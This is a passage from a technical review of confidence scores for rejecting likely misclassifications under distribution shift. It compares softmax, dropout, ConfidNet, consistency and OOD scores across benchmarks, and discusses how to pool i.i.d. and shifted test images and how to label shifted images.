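| | Maximum softmax | 62.3 / 69.5 | 76.2 / 73.2 | 89.1 / 90.3 |

The transformer on Camelyon17 shows the largest reversal. Dropout softmax has a lower AURC than plain softmax on the i.i.d. patches, but nearly five times its AURC at the new hospital. Most of this gap comes from the dropout network's classification errors. Its accuracy there is 60.5%, so even a perfect confidence score would give it an AURC of about 91 on the table's scale, which is worse than the 62.5 that plain softmax reached with the other network.

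The AUGRC formula can be used to split the gap roughly into the effects of accuracy and ranking. From the accuracies and AUROC_f in the table, AUGRC at the new hospital is about 0.043 for plain softmax and 0.163 for dropout softmax. If the dropout network had kept its low accuracy but ranked its predictions as well as the plain network, its AUGRC would still have been about 0.129, so the loss of accuracy accounts for around 70% of the gap. Changing AUROC_f before accuracy raises this share to about 84%.

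On Camelyon17, the two transformers differ in learning rate as well as dropout. Jaeger and colleagues chose the rate separately for each network, and the dropout network's was three times as high. Either difference could have caused the poor accuracy at the new hospital, so the result is weak evidence against averaging over dropout passes itself. The problem did not show up on the i.i.d. patches, where both networks classified 99.6% correctly.

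The i.i.d. advantage of dropout was also tiny. An accuracy of 99.6% leaves about 130 failures among 32,560 patches, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.09 depends on where those few failures fall in the confidence ranking. In a separate table on rounding errors, Jaeger and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.95% and an AURC of 1.007 for a transformer with plain softmax on the same dataset. That AURC is about ten times the 0.09 in the main results, so how the transformer was trained seems to matter much more than the choice between the two scores.

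With unseen subclasses, the transformer's reversal comes entirely from accuracy. Dropout softmax has the better AUROC_f both before and after the shift, and on the shifted images it leads on BREEDS (79.5% against 78.2%) and CIFAR-100 (83.2% against 81.8%). Its AURC on the shifted images is worse because its classifier gets fewer of them right (74.1% against 75.9% on BREEDS, and 76.7% against 79.9% on CIFAR-100).

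ConfidNet and plain softmax rank the same predictions on Camelyon17, so the difference between them doesn't come from accuracy. ConfidNet still does better at the new hospital, but its lead in AUROC_f shrinks from 6.4 points on i.i.d. data to 2.4.

The Deep Gamblers network is more accurate than the ordinary one on i.i.d. patches but less accurate at the new hospital, where the AUROC_f of its reservation score also drops by 27 points. The score's AUGRC at the new hospital is about 0.03 worse than that of plain softmax, and the network's lower accuracy accounts for roughly three fifths of this gap.

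Camelyon17 has only two classes, but every Deep Gamblers payoff that Jaeger and colleagues tried was 2.2 or higher. That is above the valid range, so training doesn't reward the network for holding anything in reserve. The output evidently still carried information, since it ranked first on the i.i.d. patches, but its collapse at the new hospital may not be typical of Deep Gamblers with a valid payoff.

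On the corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet had the best AUROC_f of all 12 scores (84.6%) but only the eighth-best AURC. Jaeger and colleagues trained the network for the plain softmax score without dropout, and it classified 47.4% of these images correctly, compared with 44.9% for ConfidNet's network. Predictive entropy used a network trained with dropout that was as accurate as ConfidNet's, but its AUROC_f (81.9%) and AURC (308, against 290 for ConfidNet) were both clearly worse.

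FD-Shifts compares pairs of a classifier and a confidence score, which is the right comparison for someone about to train a system from scratch. A hospital that has already bought a classifier needs to know which score best ranks that classifier's mistakes below its correct predictions, and this can be a different score from the one in the best pair.

### One classifier, many corruptions

Studies that compute every score for the same classifier address the hospital's question directly. Kalita and Singh did this in 2026 with a family of scores that measure whether a prediction is stable under small changes to the image. They rotate the image by two degrees, brighten it, raise its contrast, blur it, add faint noise and compress it. Their consistency score is high if the predicted class stays the same and the confidence barely changes.

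The softmax result holds on clean images. Across 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, the maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC_f of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for the consistency score, 0.804 for the maximum logit and 0.784 for the energy score. The consistency score also needs seven passes through the network instead of one.

One score, the confidence averaged over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image, did beat plain softmax. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC_f was 0.939, against 0.920 for softmax, but the two tied at 0.865 in a separate group of 13 networks. Dropout averaging also beat softmax with the convolutional networks in FD-Shifts, and both scores are still averages of softmax outputs.

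Kalita and Singh also explain why consistency adds so little on clean images. Let $\gamma$ be the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits when the image is altered. The predicted class can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The margin is already part of the classifier's output, so consistency can add information only if wrong predictions move further than correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images by margin. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC_f of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

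They then tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Over all corruptions, softmax (0.835) stayed slightly ahead of consistency (0.828), and predictive entropy (0.837) was marginally ahead of both. But the results varied by corruption type, with consistency beating the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 under the four noise corruptions and losing to it by about 0.04 under blur.

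The most useful check under noise was whether the prediction stayed the same after the image was blurred. This check alone reached 0.878, while the margin reached 0.753. Noise makes these networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. All the scores were applied to the same predictions, so a change in accuracy cannot explain this reversal.

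Users can benefit from the consistency measures only if they know the shift in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine these measures with the ordinary confidence scores. On noise, this raised AUROC_f by 0.13 when the training set included labelled images with the same corruption, and by 0.067 when it included other kinds of noise. The gain was only 0.009 after training on clean images, and 0.002 after training on blur, weather and digital corruptions. When blur was left out of training instead, the combination scored 0.046 lower than confidence alone.

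Even a score that wins under every corruption separately can lose on a mixture of them. In a mixture, AUROC_f also compares correct predictions on blurred images with failures on noisy ones, and the results for blur alone and noise alone contain no such pairs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compares softmax probability, entropy, logit margin and energy on a ResNet-50 classifier with 15 corruptions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In this experiment the risk was small, because the 95% interval for each winner's lead stayed above −0.01 at the mixture chosen for testing.

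Softmax confidence may handle corruption better than new subclasses. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) matches corruptions and unseen subclasses, such as an unfamiliar kind of snake, so that both reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy by the same amount. Average confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but by only 9.9 under the subclass shift.

This measures average confidence, not how well confidence ranks the predictions. FD-Shifts has more direct evidence on the ranking. For its convolutional networks, the AUROC_f of maximum softmax fell from 93.7% to 86.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 93.8% to 78.0% on the unseen subclasses of BREEDS. The datasets and the losses of accuracy differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But another score would not have helped much on BREEDS, where all 12 scores had an AUROC_f between 75.9% and 78.6%.

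### Why softmax can survive a shift

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of image $x$ among correctly classified images, and $p_w(x)$ its density among wrongly classified ones. The lemma implies that the best possible confidence score is

$$g(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

or any score that puts the images in the same order. For a given coverage, no other score has a lower selective risk.

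Heng and Soh prove that the maximum softmax probability is optimal in this sense if it equals the true chance of a correct prediction for every image. Modern networks rarely meet this condition, but a weaker one is enough. Because only the order matters, the true chance of being correct just has to rise whenever the softmax probability rises. For example, the ranking is not harmed if a classifier is right 80% of the time when its softmax probability is 99%, and 60% of the time when it is 90%.

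This helps explain how softmax can remain competitive on shifted images even though its probabilities are badly wrong. It also implies that softmax should fail when images with the same confidence have different chances of being classified correctly. Kalita and Singh found this under noise, where blurring revealed differences that the original confidence did not show.

The logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is closely related to softmax. Heng and Soh credit Liang and colleagues with proposing it as a score for selective classification in 2024, and found in their own tests that it generally beat the maximum softmax probability. One advantage is that scaling all logits by a positive constant never changes the order of the margins, but it can change the order of the softmax probabilities. Suppose one image has logits of 4, 2 and −10 and another has 5, 2.7 and 2.7. The first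 has the higher maximum softmax probability (0.88 against 0.83), but if all logits are multiplied by four, the second comes out slightly ahead. The second image has the larger margin in both cases (2.3 against 2 before scaling).

With two classes, as in Camelyon17, the margin, the maximum softmax probability and the entropy rank images identically, so such datasets can't show which of the three is best.

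### Newer scores and vision-language models

Heng and Soh also propose two scores that estimate the likelihood ratio from a network's internal features. The first adapts the Mahalanobis distance by computing it twice, once to the correctly classified training images and once to the wrongly classified ones. With $d_c(x)$ and $d_w(x)$ for the smallest of these distances over all classes, the score is

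$$g(x)=d_w(x)-d_c(x).$$

One score uses class averages to give an image high confidence if it is closer to images the classifier got right than to images it got wrong. The other score uses the nearest individual training images instead of class averages. Heng and Soh also suggest adding a distance score to a logit-based one, since the two rely on different information.

They tested covariate shifts with ordinary supervised classifiers and with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as class names. They report that their methods consistently beat the baselines, including softmax. This goes against the FD-Shifts result but doesn't directly contradict it, because Jaeger and colleagues ran their benchmark before these scores existed.

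The theory supports this success less than it may seem to, because the optimal score depends on where correct and wrong predictions lie in the test data, and Heng and Soh estimate both regions from training images. Under a shift, mistakes may occur in quite different places. A network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly also leaves very few mistakes to learn from. The case for these scores therefore rests mainly on the experiments, and an independent test on new cameras or hospitals would strengthen it considerably.

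*ViLU* (2025) compares confidence scores for CLIP on 13 image datasets. The baseline, MCM, applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the class names and takes the maximum. It beat Doctor and Rel-U, two more complex scores designed for ordinary classifiers, but LVU, BayesVLM and ViLU itself, which learn more from data, did better.

LVU beat MCM when the candidate texts were a fixed list of classes, but not when they were full captions. BayesVLM beat MCM in both cases. ViLU suggests that LVU lost its advantage on captions because it uses only the image, not the texts that CLIP has to choose between.

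It isn't obvious whether tests like these are i.i.d. for CLIP. It was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures and not on any one benchmark's training set, so a test image may or may not resemble its training data. For a learned confidence score, the test is i.i.d. if the developers fit the score on images from the same dataset. ConfidNet also looked better than softmax on the CIFAR datasets where it was introduced, but on iWildCam its AURC was later about twice that of softmax (lower is better), even for images from cameras in the training set.

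## Should i.i.d. and shifted images be scored together?

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks that evaluate confidence scores separately on i.i.d. and shifted images. In use, a classifier usually receives both kinds together. For example, a wildlife survey that moves ten of its 100 cameras to a new valley sends the pictures from all of them to one classifier, probably with one confidence threshold. A benchmark can imitate this by combining its i.i.d. and shifted images into a single test set. This may change the ranking of confidence scores, and the ranking may also depend on the share of shifted images in the combined set.

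### What each design can show

Evaluating i.i.d. and shifted images separately better shows where a confidence score fails. If the score works well on familiar tissue slides and badly on slides from a new hospital, a single pooled result may hide the difference.

If the sets are scored separately, the benchmark's makers also don't have to choose what share of the images should be shifted, a choice for which they rarely have a good basis. If Jaeger and colleagues had merged their i.i.d. and covariate-shifted images, the shifted share would have been 72% on Camelyon17, 86% on iWildCam and 99% on CIFAR-10, determined only by how many test images of each kind were available.

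The main argument for pooling is that grading each set separately doesn't measure how a confidence score ranks images from one set against images from the other. Suppose a score gives 0.9 to every correct prediction and 0.8 to every failure on i.i.d. images, but 0.7 and 0.6 on shifted images. Its AUROC_f is a perfect 1 on each set, yet no single threshold separates correct predictions from failures on both. A threshold of 0.85 rejects every correct prediction on the shifted images, and a threshold of 0.65 accepts every failure on the i.i.d. images.

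A team could use separate confidence thresholds for i.i.d. and shifted images if it knew which were which. It does know when the shift comes from a new camera or hospital, so the argument for scoring the images together is weaker there. The argument is stronger for shifts the team may not notice, such as condensation on a lens or a gradual change in patients.

### Two scores that change places

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of i.i.d. images and 50% of shifted images right, and a benchmark compares two confidence scores for it. Score A ranks a random correct prediction above a random failure 70% of the time, whichever sets the two images come from. Score B is random within each set but gives every shifted image a lower confidence than every i.i.d. image. When the two sets are scored separately, A has an AUROC of 0.70 on each and B has 0.50.

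A still gets 0.70 when the images are pooled. To find B's grade, we can count the pairs of one correct prediction and one failure. A pool of 500 i.i.d. and 500 shifted images has 450 correct predictions and 50 failures on the i.i.d. images, and 250 of each on the shifted ones. A pool of 900 i.i.d. and 100 shifted images has 810 correct predictions and 90 failures on the i.i.d. images, and 50 of each on the shifted ones.

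| Correct prediction on | Failure on | Pairs that B orders correctly | Pairs, half shifted | Pairs, a tenth shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. image | i.i.d. image | half | 22,500 | 72,900 |
| i.i.d. image | shifted image | all | 112,500 | 40,500 |
| shifted image | i.i.d. image | none | 12,500 | 4,500 |
| shifted image | shifted image | half | 62,500 | 2,500 |
| Total | | | 210,000 | 120,400 |

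When half the pool is shifted, B orders 155,000 of 210,000 pairs correctly, so its AUROC_f is 0.74, which is higher than A's. When a tenth is shifted, B orders 78,200 of 120,400 pairs correctly, and its AUROC_f of 0.65 is lower than A's.

For any shifted share $s$, let $a_{\text{iid}}$ and $a_{\text{sh}}$ be the accuracies on the two sets and $a=(1-s)\,a_{\text{iid}}+s\,a_{\text{sh}}$ the accuracy on the pool. The same count then gives

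$$\text{AUROC}_f(B)=\frac12+\frac{s(1-s)\,(a_{\text{iid}}-a_{\text{sh}})}{2a(1-a)}.$$

B matches A when a sixth of the pool (about 17%) is shifted. It peaks at 0.75 when the share is 37.5%, and drops below A again above 64%, because most pairs then lie within the shifted set, where B is random. Whoever builds this benchmark could therefore make either score rank higher by choosing the share of shifted images.

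B's advantage in the half-and-half pool is still real. If a team uses B to accept the most confident half of the predictions, it accepts exactly the i.i.d. images, and 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong. With A, about 18% would be wrong, assuming that its confidences for correct and wrong predictions are normally distributed with equal variance. However, no threshold gets B's selective risk below 10%, so a team that needs 95% accuracy on accepted predictions can't use B.

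### What noticing the shift is worth

B detects only the shift, which helps to filter out failures because failures are more common among the shifted images. According to the formula, B's advantage over random guessing is proportional to the difference in accuracy, $a_{\text{iid}}-a_{\text{sh}}$. If the classifier were equally accurate on both sets, B would get 0.50 in any pool.

The difference of 40 percentage points in the example is large. The table gives the formula's results for pools of half i.i.d. and half shifted images, using the accuracies of Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional networks.

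| Dataset and shift | Accuracy, i.i.d. / shifted | AUROC_f of a perfect shift detector that is random otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 92.7% / 63.6% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 94.3% / 72.8% | 0.70 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 94.0% / 73.9% | 0.69 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 76.2% / 73.2% | 0.52 |

On iWildCam, recognising a new camera would add almost nothing to a method's score when i.i.d. and shifted images are pooled. Recognising the shift would add a good deal on the other three datasets, but the maximum softmax probability already scores between 0.71 and 0.94 there when the i.i.d. and shifted sets are evaluated separately, and its values also tend to be lower on shifted images. A pure shift detector would therefore probably not beat it on any of the four datasets.

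Suppose a third score combines both abilities, putting every i.i.d. image above every shifted one, as B does, but ordering the images within each set as A does. On separate sets it gets the same 0.70 as A. In the half-and-half pool it gets 0.82, and in a pool with a tenth of the images shifted it gets 0.77. On a benchmark with separate sets, the third score would tie with A despite being much better in mixed use. This seems to me the best reason to pool the sets, or at least to publish something about how each score orders i.i.d. images relative to shifted ones.

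### Question answering, pooled and unpooled

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, designed their experiments around scoring i.i.d. and shifted questions together. They trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage, and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other sources, such as news articles or trivia. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but 18% to 48% of those from the other sources.

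They compared the maximum softmax probability with a calibrator, a small added model that predicts whether an answer is right from the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. One version was trained only on SQuAD questions, and another was also trained on questions from a second source that was never used in the test. The table shows how many questions each system could answer at a given accuracy. The last row is calculated from the published accuracies and is not one of their results.

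| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and a second source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |
| Perfect source detector, random otherwise | about 51% | 0% |

A score that only detected whether a question came from SQuAD would beat softmax at 80% accuracy. The model's accuracy on SQuAD is almost exactly 80%, just high enough for the score to accept all the SQuAD questions, which are half the pool. The 80% target therefore unusually favours source detection. At 90% accuracy such a score would fail completely. The calibrator also leads at 90%, so it must have learned more than where a question came from.

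Still, some of its gain probably does come from recognising the source. Without passage length, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, and Kamath and colleagues note that passage length differs greatly between the sources. (It also carries ordinary information, since a longer passage offers more possible wrong answers.)

Softmax did poorly in the mixture because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a softmax probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. When Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions, softmax did about as well as the calibrator in AURC when all or none of the questions came from SQuAD, and the calibrator's lead was largest in between. They changed the calibrator's training mixture along with the test mixture, so this comparison doesn't isolate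 the effect of the test share.

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, scored i.i.d. and shifted test sets separately. They divided 17 datasets into i.i.d. data, data from other sources, and adversarial data designed to mislead a model. No method beat the maximum softmax probability consistently and by a considerable margin in all three settings.

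One of their experiments is close to that of Kamath and colleagues, with the same type of language model, the same six sources of questions and a similar calibrator trained on SQuAD. The calibrator lowered AURC (multiplied by 100) from 6.71 to 6.15 on SQuAD and from 46.73 to 45.93 on the other sources. In the pooled test, the SQuAD-only calibrator had lowered it from 20.54 to 19.27, a larger absolute gain but a slightly smaller relative gain than on SQuAD alone (6% against 8%). The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and their verdicts on calibrators differ partly because the pooled test also measures how questions from different sources are ranked against each other.

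Varshney and colleagues' separate results for each test set also show that pooling can hide opposite effects. For a model trained to recognise duplicate questions, Monte Carlo dropout lowered AURC from 31.7 to 23.6 on data from other sources, but raised it from 60.9 to 62.5 on adversarial pairs. If the two sets were pooled, dropout could look helpful or harmful depending on how many adversarial pairs were included.

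### Retention curves on the Shifts data

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue for pooling on more general grounds. Researchers had usually measured robustness by the loss of accuracy on shifted data, and uncertainty by how well a score separates shifted from familiar data. Malinin and colleagues call these "two halves of a common whole" because a model can be right on a shifted input and wrong on a familiar one. Jaeger and colleagues later gave the same reason against outlier labels. Malinin and colleagues also assume that nobody knows at test time which inputs are shifted.

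Their main tool is the error-retention curve. It replaces the model's predictions with the true answers, least confident first, as if a person were correcting them. The curve plots the average error over the whole pool against the share of predictions that remain. For a classifier, this average error is the generalized risk, so the area under the curve is the same as AUGRC.

The benchmark covers weather forecasts, machine translation and the movement of vehicles around a self-driving car. In the weather task, the training data come from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, while the shifted test data come from snowy and polar climates between May and July. The shifted data make up 51% of the pool (576,626 of 1,137,731 records). In the driving task, the published averages imply a shifted share of about a fifth. A pooled grade therefore weights the shifted data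 differently from task to task, even within one benchmark.

Ten models together predicted one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation for each weather record. They were right on 68.2% of familiar records and 46.7% of shifted ones. Malinin and colleagues evaluated several scores by how well they identified the correct predictions in the pooled records and how well they distinguished shifted records from familiar ones.

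| Score from the ten models | Identifying correct predictions (area under F1 curve, %) | Detecting the shift (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top class | 58.2 | 66.2 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 57.9 | 66.8 |
| Disagreement between the models | 57.0 | 83.4 |

Disagreement was much better at detecting the shift but slightly worse at identifying correct predictions, even though half the pool was shifted. This may be because, under the formula for score B, a perfect shift detector that is otherwise random would get an AUROC_f of only 0.61 with these accuracies. Ordinary confidence gets about 0.70, calculated from the published area under the error-retention curve. Pooling therefore doesn't automatically favour shift detectors, and the 21-point difference in accuracy here was too small for it to do so.

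Malinin and colleagues added the F1 curve because error-retention curves can depend more on a model's accuracy than on the quality of its confidence scores. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) keeps the joint retention curves for two more tasks.

### When some failures cost more

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study pools in which the shifted images belong to unknown classes, so accepting any of them is a failure. They find that the relative performance of methods depends on the share of such images, where the images come from, and how heavily accepting one is penalized compared with an ordinary mistake.

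Weighting failures by the harm they do affects the comparison much as changing the share of shifted images does. In the two-score example with a tenth of the pool shifted, B scored 0.65 and A scored 0.70. If each pair counts in proportion to the harm its failure does, B ties with A once a failure on a shifted image does about one and a half times as much harm as one on an i.i.d. image. A team may well know the harm its failures do better than it knows its share of shifted images, but a benchmark's makers usually know neither.

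Xia and Bouganis propose a combined score that mostly keeps the softmax ordering but lowers confidence on images whose internal features look unfamiliar. They report that it matched or beat plain softmax across many datasets and networks, while existing OOD detectors did not.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that the best rule for such a pool uses both the classifier's expected error on an image and the likelihood ratio between familiar and unfamiliar data. They also prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can be guaranteed to learn this rule from familiar data alone. Their method also learns from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a team could collect from its new cameras.

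The system in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores for whether an image is familiar and whether the prediction is correct, and it accepts a prediction only if both are high enough. In one example, a network with standard training had better confidence scores on CIFAR-100, while a network trained with CutMix, which pastes parts of images together, was better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar. The standard network did better when the two sets of images were pooled.

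Part of the reported benefit of using two scores comes from one of the metrics, which takes the best result over all pairs of thresholds on the evaluation set itself. Under this metric, using two scores can never look worse than using one of them alone. Li and colleagues found a clear benefit for images very different from the training data, but little for images similar to it.

### Separate results with a mixing curve

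A benchmark could report separate grades for i.i.d. and shifted images and add a curve that shows the pooled grade at every share of shifted images. For AUROC_f, this takes only six numbers: the classifier's accuracy on each set, the AUROC_f within each set, and the chance that a correct prediction from one set outranks a failure from the other, in both directions. The pooled AUGRC can be computed from the same numbers, but the benchmark's makers would have to recompute AURC at each share by giving the shifted images more or less weight.

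For the scores in the worked example, the curve looks like this:

| Shifted share of the pool | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Combined score | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The two ends of the curve are the separate grades, so the curve keeps all the information they give. It also shows that the combined score is the best choice at any mixed share, so a team can choose it without knowing its own share. To choose between A and B, the team would need at least a rough estimate of that share. When two scores use the same classifier, their AUROC_f curves cross at most twice, so a few points are enough to find the crossings.

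Such curves can't be computed from the existing separate results; they require the individual confidences. In a half-and-half pool of Camelyon17 patches, about 54% of the pairs used to evaluate the plain softmax score would compare predictions from different sets, and results computed within each set contain no information about those pairs.

Each curve varies the amount of only one kind of shift. For Koh and colleagues' network, the fifth hospital in Camelyon17 was much harder than the fourth. A score that only separated the new hospital's images from the i.i.d. ones would get 0.61 in a pool split equally between i.i.d. images and images from the fourth hospital, and 0.69 if the shifted half came from the fifth. A curve drawn for one hospital may therefore mislead a team that works with the other.

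A single curve is no longer enough when there are several kinds of shift. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* proves that, for any number k, a score can win within every group and in every mixture of up to k groups, yet lose when all the groups are mixed. In the paper's construction, this score ranks predictions perfectly within each group but places the groups in an order unrelated to correctness. If half the predictions in each group are failures, its AUROC is 0.75 with two equally common groups and 0.53 with fifteen.

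Such reversals also occur in real data, though not often in the image experiment. With 15 types of corruption as the groups, the researchers used half of the data to find 14 comparisons in which one score won under every type. On the other half, they confirmed that 10 of these wins held for every possible mixture, left three undecided, and found a mixture that reversed the remaining one by at least 0.05. When they grouped the corruptions into four families, all 15 such wins held. By contrast, in a language model's answers to four sets of questions, 66 of 595 pairs of uncertainty scores included one score that won on every set but lost in some mixture of the sets.

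Giving each score the same distribution of values in every group removed all 66 reversals. But this requires knowing which group each input belongs to, and it discards any information in the score about which groups are risky, which would reduce score B to random numbers.

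## Should a shifted image that is classified correctly be rejected?

Suppose condensation blurs a picture of a deer and the classifier still answers "deer". Jaeger and colleagues count this prediction as correct, so a good confidence score should be high enough to accept it. Other benchmarks count the picture as an outlier because of the blur, and they penalize a confidence score for being high.

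### Three labelling rules

The first rule treats every shifted image as an outlier, whether it shows a blurred deer or an animal absent from the training data. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, give Generalized ODIN, a 2020 OOD detection method, as an example.

Under the second rule, a detector should accept every image of a familiar class, shifted or not, and reject only images of new classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced this rule in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* because they found no consensus on covariate shift. Earlier tests had either left out shifted images of familiar classes or treated them as outliers.

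The third rule accepts correct predictions and rejects failures, which include all new-class images. Jaeger and colleagues make it one of their three requirements for a common test, and Averly and Chao use it under the name "model-specific" detection.

Suppose a test set has 100 i.i.d. images, 100 shifted images of familiar classes and 100 images of unknown classes. The classifier gets 90 of the i.i.d. images and 50 of the shifted ones right. The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each rule. The AUROC_f values assume that the detector orders the images randomly within the accepted group and within the rejected group.

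| Images to reject | Number rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Failures accepted | AUROC_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifted and new-class images | 200 | 50 | 10 | 0.79 |
| New-class images only | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.81 |
| All failures | 160 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the second detector, 30% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, even though the detector had performed its task perfectly. With the first detector, only 10% would be wrong, but it would have rejected all 50 correct predictions on shifted images.

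Conversely, a score that ranks all 140 correct predictions above all 160 failures has an AUROC of 0.83 with labels from the first rule and 0.85 with labels from the second. Both values are below 1 because the score gives low confidence to wrong predictions on familiar classes.

Averly and Chao point out that the first two rules are special cases of the third. If the classifier got every i.i.d. image right and every shifted image wrong, its failures would be exactly the 200 images that the first rule rejects. If it got every i.i.d. and shifted image right, only the 100 new-class images would be failures. Real classifiers fall between these two cases.

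### Full-spectrum evaluation

Yang and colleagues call the second rule full-spectrum detection. They also proposed a score for it, SEM, which combines two probability estimates. One uses high-level features that reflect both the object and the style, and the other uses low-level statistics that reflect only the style. Combining them should cancel out the style, so that a sketch of a dog scores about the same as a photograph of one. They report that SEM clearly beat earlier methods on three benchmarks they built for this task.

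In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to many more methods. In their standard test, a score has to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from images of new classes. The full-spectrum test keeps the new-class images but adds three kinds of shifted images to the group the score should accept: corrupted photographs, renditions such as cartoons and paintings, and photographs that other researchers collected later by a similar procedure.

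On the harder new-class images, most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC. Four of them show how much the ranking can change:

| Method | Standard AUROC (%) | Full-spectrum AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 60.8 |
| SHE (similarity to a stored template for each class) | 73.8 | 61.2 |
| GradNorm (size of a gradient in the last layer) | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| MOS (classes sorted into groups, with a score based on the groups) | 72.9 | 66.2 |

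The order reverses completely. MOS lost the least of the methods tested, but it needs its own training, and its network is less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard ResNet-50 (72.8% against 76.2%).

Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are sensitive to covariate shift and tend to flag shifted images of familiar classes. That is probably true, but part of the drop comes from the labels, which mark these images as ones to accept even when the classifier gets them wrong. The ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.2% of the images to be accepted in the standard test and only 54.4% in the full-spectrum test. Given the sizes of the image sets, this means it classified only about 35% of the shifted images correctly.

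A flawless failure detector would therefore do worse in the full-spectrum test as well. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the images to be accepted, and the score puts every correct prediction above every failure but orders the failures randomly, its AUROC is

$$a+\frac{1-a}{2}=\frac{1+a}{2}.$$

This gives 0.88 in the standard test and 0.77 in the full-spectrum test, a fall of 11 points even though the score perfectly separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Softmax fell by 15 points. A drop of this size is a problem for someone who wants to find new classes, but it doesn't show that the score became worse at finding failures.

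Zhang, Yang and colleagues defend the rule with two arguments. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something unknown. Second, a system usually withholds its answer when it flags an image, so flagging shifted images wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. The first argument is convincing if the aim is to discover new classes. The second applies only to the shifted images that the classifier gets right, about a third of them here, because withholding the answer on the others would have prevented mistakes.

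The correctly classified third is still a problem. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares the values that seven detectors give to new-class images and to correctly classified shifted images, including both corruptions and renditions. For all seven detectors, the values of the two groups overlap considerably, so a threshold that rejects a large share of the new-class images also rejects many correct predictions. Such a threshold does badly under both the second and third rules.

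Better training can help. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on the combined familiar-class images from 54.4% to 57.5%. It also raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the benchmark, but raised softmax's only to 63.1%.

### Six classifiers under the failure rule

Averly and Chao tested the third rule with six ImageNet classifiers: four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a version of CLIP. They compared five scores, none of which changes the classifier's predictions, on ordinary photographs and four sets of shifted ones.

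On ordinary photographs, the maximum softmax probability rejected failures better than the other four scores for every classifier. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of the ResNet-50's correct predictions, it still accepted 62% of the wrong ones, compared with 71% for the maximum logit and 90% for GradNorm.

Averly and Chao applied the same thresholds to the shifted images. The table shows the results for the ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings and other renditions. The network classified 36.2% of these images correctly. The ViM score combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the image's features are.

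| Score | Correct predictions accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.8% | 34.2% |
| Maximum logit | 51.0% | 5.0% |
| Energy | 46.4% | 4.2% |
| ViM | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| GradNorm | 86.0% | 64.1% |

The maximum logit, energy and ViM reject about half of the renditions that the network classifies correctly. Under the first rule this would count in their favour. Averly and Chao instead use F1, which combines the share of correct predictions that a score accepts with the share of accepted predictions that are correct. On the renditions, softmax has an F1 of 0.70 and the maximum logit 0.64. Softmax generally had the best F1 on the other shifted sets too, but on sketches, for example, the maximum logit was slightly ahead with the ResNet-50 (0.58 against 0.56).

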